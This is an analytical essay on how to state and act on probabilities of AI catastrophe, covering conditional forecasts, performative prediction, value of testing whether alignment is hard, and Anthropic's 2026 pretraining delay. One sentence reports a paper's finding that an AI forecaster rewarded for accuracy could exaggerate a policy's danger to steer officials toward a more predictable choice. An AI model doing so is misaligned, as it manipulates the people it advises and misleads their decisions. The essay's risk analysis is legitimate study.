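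A forecaster who summarises a range with one figure should also say whether it is the middle value or the average. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but prefers to show the whole spread of possible risks because it covers several orders of magnitude. If someone considers chances of 0.1%, 1.6% and 25% equally believable, the middle figure is 1.6%, but their credence in a catastrophe should be the average, 8.9%. A reader who doesn't know which of the two a forecaster has published could be wrong about the risk by a factor of more than five.

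Forecasters leave out the last row most often, but it makes the estimate partly checkable. The weighted average of the two later figures is today's 10% (0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 7.5%), so readers can confirm that the forecaster is consistent. In 2031 they can also check whether the estimate changed as the forecaster said it would, decades before anyone can score the 10%.

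## What should be done with a number that will change?

The invented estimate of 10% was based on the assumption that governments would respond to AI about as firmly as they have since 2023. Every unconditional estimate depends on some assumption like this, because what laboratories and governments do affects the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

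Others agree that choices matter but doubt that careful development is enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing AI down for many years. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. These writers disagree about the probability of catastrophe *if developers are careful*, and a single P(doom) from each of them would not show this disagreement.

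### If we carry on, or allowing for our response

Suppose two forecasters both publish a 10% probability of AI catastrophe. Both think there is a 70% chance that governments will take strong action, and that such action would remove 70% of the risk. The first means 10% if people carry on as they are, while the second means 10% after allowing for what governments will probably do.

| | If governments do not act | If they act | Allowing for both possibilities |
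|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 3% | 5.1% |
| Second forecaster | 19.6% | 5.9% | 10% |

The second forecaster thinks AI is about twice as dangerous as the first does. If governments announced that they would not act, the first forecaster could keep publishing 10%, but the second would have to move to 19.6%. A minister deciding whether to act needs to know how much difference action would make, which is 7 percentage points for the first forecaster and nearly 14 for the second. Ord shows this difference for all risks together by giving both his estimate of 1 in 6 and the 1 in 3 he would expect if humanity mostly ignored the dangers.

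Forecasters may not notice whether their figure assumes that people will respond to the danger. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional probabilities because they make such assumptions explicit. It borrows Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much societies adapt. Someone who imagines a danger growing for twenty years while nobody reacts has made a conditional estimate, even if they present it as an unconditional forecast.

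### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing an estimate can change how people respond. A prediction is called performative if it affects the outcome it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that this effect can make a forecast inaccurate or self-fulfilling. For example, drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may avoid it and leave it clear.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem invalidated economic forecasts. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), he argued that any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the result. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can account for people's reaction and look for a number that will still be right after they hear it.

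Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 15% if nobody publishes an estimate, and each percentage point in a published estimate alarms people enough to remove half a point of risk. If the published estimate is p, then

actual risk = 15% − 0.5 × p

If a forecaster publishes 15%, the risk falls to 7.5%, so the forecast is twice the resulting risk, but if the forecaster publishes 10%, the risk falls to 10% and the forecast is right.

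This solution works if the reaction is gradual. But if the risk is 15% without government action, and governments cut it to 5% only when an estimate exceeds 10%, no published number is right. Any estimate up to 10% is too low, and any higher estimate is too high.

Even an accurate forecast can do harm. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find predictions that remain well calibrated even when they influence events, but warns that these predictions are not always desirable. Suppose people work hard on safety if the published estimate of catastrophe is below 50%, which leaves a risk of 5%, and give up in despair if it is 50% or higher, which leaves a risk of 60%. Estimates of 5% and 60% would both be accurate, but publishing the second would make catastrophe far more likely. Amodei (2026) addresses this danger in *The Adolescence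 of Technology*, where he calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.

Forecasts of how fast AI will advance can have similar effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring the technology sooner. Its example is Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve steadily. Chip manufacturers turned the law into a shared timetable because each of them feared falling behind it.

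A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by estimating the risk under each possible response, without predicting which response people will choose. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) finds that an AI forecaster rewarded for accuracy could exaggerate the danger of one policy so that officials choose another whose results are easier to predict. The paper's remedy is to make forecasters compete against one another.

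### Predicting a choice while making it

An outside forecaster can assign a probability to a minister signing an AI treaty. Philosophers disagree about whether the minister can sensibly do the same while still deciding.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that people cannot assign probabilities to their own choices while they are still deciding. Rabinowicz (2002) reconstructs Spohn's argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* The argument treats a probability as the price a person would pay for a bet, as a share of the prize. Suppose signing is worth 10 to the minister and refusing is worth 7, and someone offers a bet that the minister will refuse. If the bet costs 95 and pays 100, the minister can take it and refuse to sign, for a total of 12, which is better than signing. If the bet costs 1 and pays 3, taking it and refusing brings only 9, so the minister should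 turn it down. The minister would therefore buy the bet at 95% of the prize but not at 33%, which makes no sense if the price measures how probable they think a refusal is.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues that a minister who prefers signing would pay any price up to the full prize for a bet on signing, because they can make sure of winning. If that price is their probability of signing, they are already certain that they will sign. Refusing is then no longer a real possibility, and there is nothing left to decide. Levi's objection is that such probabilities are useless for deciding what to do, not that they are incoherent.

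Rabinowicz replies that a bet combined with signing is different from the bet alone, and that a minister with any doubt about signing would not pay full price for the bet alone. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also rejects the arguments for Levi's view. He adds that if Levi were right, people would have gaps in their credences whenever they deliberated, which would be a problem for the foundations of Bayesian reasoning. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek, says he overlooked the most plausible version of the view.

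The dispute makes less difference to decisions about AI than one might expect. The restriction covers only the options a person is choosing among now, so the minister can still forecast what other governments will do. The minister also doesn't need a probability of signing to choose. Rabinowicz points out that the choice depends on the probability of each consequence given each action, which here means the probability of catastrophe if the minister signs and the probability if the minister doesn't. Likewise, the head of an AI laboratory has no use for a P(doom) that includes a forecast of their own recklessness, because they would be treating as fixed something they are about to decide.

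### What a test is worth

Whether a probability of catastrophe is a known chance or a belief that evidence could change also affects what to do today. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of a test. Someone who looks at the result before choosing can expect

P(E₁) × value of the best act given E₁ + P(E₂) × value of the best act given E₂ + …

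The expected value of choosing after the test can't be less than that of the best act chosen without it, because the person can still choose that act whatever the result. It is higher if at least one possible result would lead them to choose something better. The proof assumes that the person will update by Bayes' rule, that all the options stay open, and that running the test doesn't change the outcome.

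In the hard-or-easy example, the overall probability of catastrophe was 10.8%. Suppose that building powerful AI successfully is worth 1, a catastrophe costs 20, and stopping is worth 0. Going ahead is then worth

0.892 × 1 − 0.108 × 20 = −1.27

so it is better to stop. With these values, going ahead is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

| State of knowledge | Probability of catastrophe | Value of going ahead | Better choice |
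|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is known to be hard | 50% | −9.5 | Stop |
| Alignment is known to be easy | 1% | 0.79 | Go ahead |
| Nobody knows which | 10.8% | −1.27 | Stop |

Now suppose a test could first reveal whether alignment is hard or easy. There is an 80% chance that it would show alignment to be easy, in which case going ahead is worth 0.79. Otherwise people would stop. The expected value is

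0.80 × 0.79 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.632

Without the test, the best option had a value of 0, so the test is worth waiting for if the total loss from waiting is less than 0.632. But if everyone knew that the chance of catastrophe was a fixed 10.8%, no test could change the decision, so the test would be worth nothing. Two people can therefore publish the same probability, want the same things and agree that building today would be a mistake, but disagree about whether to fund research or abandon the project.

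Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test gives a warning 80% of the time if alignment is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. A clean result lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.9%, just low enough to go ahead, and the test is worth 0.126, a fifth as much as a perfect one. If the test gives a warning only 60% of the time when alignment is hard, a clean result lowers the probability to 6.4%, which is still too high to go ahead, so the test is worth nothing unless people can combine it with others.

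### Keeping the choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible step needs more than a positive expected value to justify it. Someone who builds over a wild valley can't undo it if they later learn that the valley was precious, while someone who waits can still build later. Option value is what a person gains by keeping a choice open until they know more.

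Suppose a catastrophe has a value of only −5. Going ahead today is then worth 0.892 − 0.108 × 5, or 0.35, which is better than stopping. But testing first is worth 0.75, because going ahead is worth 0.94 if alignment is easy and people can stop if it is hard. Someone who expects to learn more should therefore wait if waiting loses less than 0.40 in value, whereas building immediately would be the better choice if 10.8% were a known chance.

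The option is valuable only if people will be able to stop when the news is bad. Suppose laboratories prepare to build while researchers run the test, and competition may make it impossible to stop afterwards. With the original cost of 20, this plan beats stopping today only if the chance of being able to stop is above two thirds. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by laboratory employees, calls for this ability. It says that society may need "the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to slow all the leading developers together. Those tools can be worth creating even if nobody yet knows whether they will be needed. They also take time to create, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes politics as very slow.

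But delay causes losses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would bring such cures sooner, people will die because of a delay. If those losses come to 0.1 a year in the example with the larger loss from catastrophe, a perfect test is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about six years.

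Someone else may also build the system in the meantime. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) imagines a company that sees about an 80% chance of things going well if it builds AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If success is worth 1 and catastrophe −20, the expected value is −3.2 if the company builds it and −7.4 if the rival does. Stopping is worth 0 only if everyone stops, so a company that is sure its rivals will continue might reasonably carry on while asking governments to stop them all. But each company has an interest in believing that its rivals are more dangerous, and if they all reason this way, none will stop.

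Evidence may also come too late, as Narayanan and Kapoor grant in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If only a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe can reveal whether alignment is hard, then building it to find out is the same gamble as going ahead, worth −1.27. Useful tests have to work on weaker systems and give results that hold for stronger ones.

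Waiting for certainty is also a policy, because a government that refuses to restrict AI until somebody proves the danger has chosen to let development go ahead. Requiring proof of safety before allowing powerful AI could mean never allowing it, since a 1% risk remains even in the easy case. In the example, the government would then give up the 0.632 that a good test could have gained.

### How much risk is worth taking for growth?

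The cost of 20 was arbitrary. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use economic theory to calculate the highest risk of extinction that a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. They assume that growth can speed up enormously only if AI takes over the main decisions in the economy, because humans would decide too slowly. After a takeover, humanity either dies out at once, with probability p, or gets growth of 30% a year forever. Without a takeover, growth continues at 1.75% a year with no risk from AI.

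Let W₀ be the total welfare of the slow but safe future, and W₁ that of the fast one if it goes well. Extinction counts as zero. The planner accepts the gamble if (1 − p) × W₁ is greater than W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

In their main case, future welfare counts for 3% less with each year of delay. The result depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call relative risk aversion. If it is 1 or below, there is no limit to how well off people can become, but at 1.5, their preferred value, there is a ceiling on how well off anyone can be in a year, however rich they are. People today are already close to that ceiling in the model, so growth can add little to their welfare, while extinction can take away nearly all of it.

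The results also depend on the planner's starting point, because the model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks like a yearly income of about $47,000 divided by a minimum of $1. The last column recalculates the results for a starting point of 100 times the minimum, which would put the minimum at about $470 a year.

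| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, as published | If people start at 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

All four values of risk aversion lie within the range that Growiec and Prettner consider reasonable. Most published P(doom)s would be acceptable if the limit were 45%, but almost none would be if it were 0.28%. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to build AI because they value wealth differently. Changing only the starting point raises the highest acceptable risk in the main case 22-fold, so a government could not simply adopt 0.28% as a safety standard.

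Discounting also means that in the main case the planner would accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. Anyone who thinks people in the 23rd century matter as much as people today will reject that result.

Growiec and Prettner are firmer about safety spending, concluding that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They find that even at a risk aversion of 1, where the planner tolerates a lot of risk, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. When consumption grows by 30% a year, that sets people back by only about seven years of growth. Their conclusion about spending depends less on the exact risk than the decision to build does, but it assumes that the money would remove the danger.

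Their planner decides once and never learns anything new. Finding out first whether alignment was hard would have value only if it could change the planner's decision. With a risk limit of 0.28%, the planner would refuse to build even in the easy case, where the risk is 1%, so the information would have no value. With a limit of 6.2%, the planner would build in the easy case and refuse in the hard one.

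### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic tried to lower the risk by postponing its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

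Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland says that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research at the company continues.

Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the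 best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point. At that rate, three extra days would lower it by less than a hundredth of a point, and 126 days by about a third of a point. But this counts only the extra time. Anthropic said it aimed to make the model better protected and better aligned, and six weeks of that work could matter more than when dangerous capabilities arrive. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit, which also depends on what Anthropic would otherwise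 have done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had reached a natural break between two stages of training, in which case the announcement would have changed very little.

The delay is also evidence about how a leading laboratory behaves under pressure, which bears on its future decisions. A forecaster who had assumed that no company would slow down voluntarily could reasonably lower their estimate by more than the three-day delay alone would justify.
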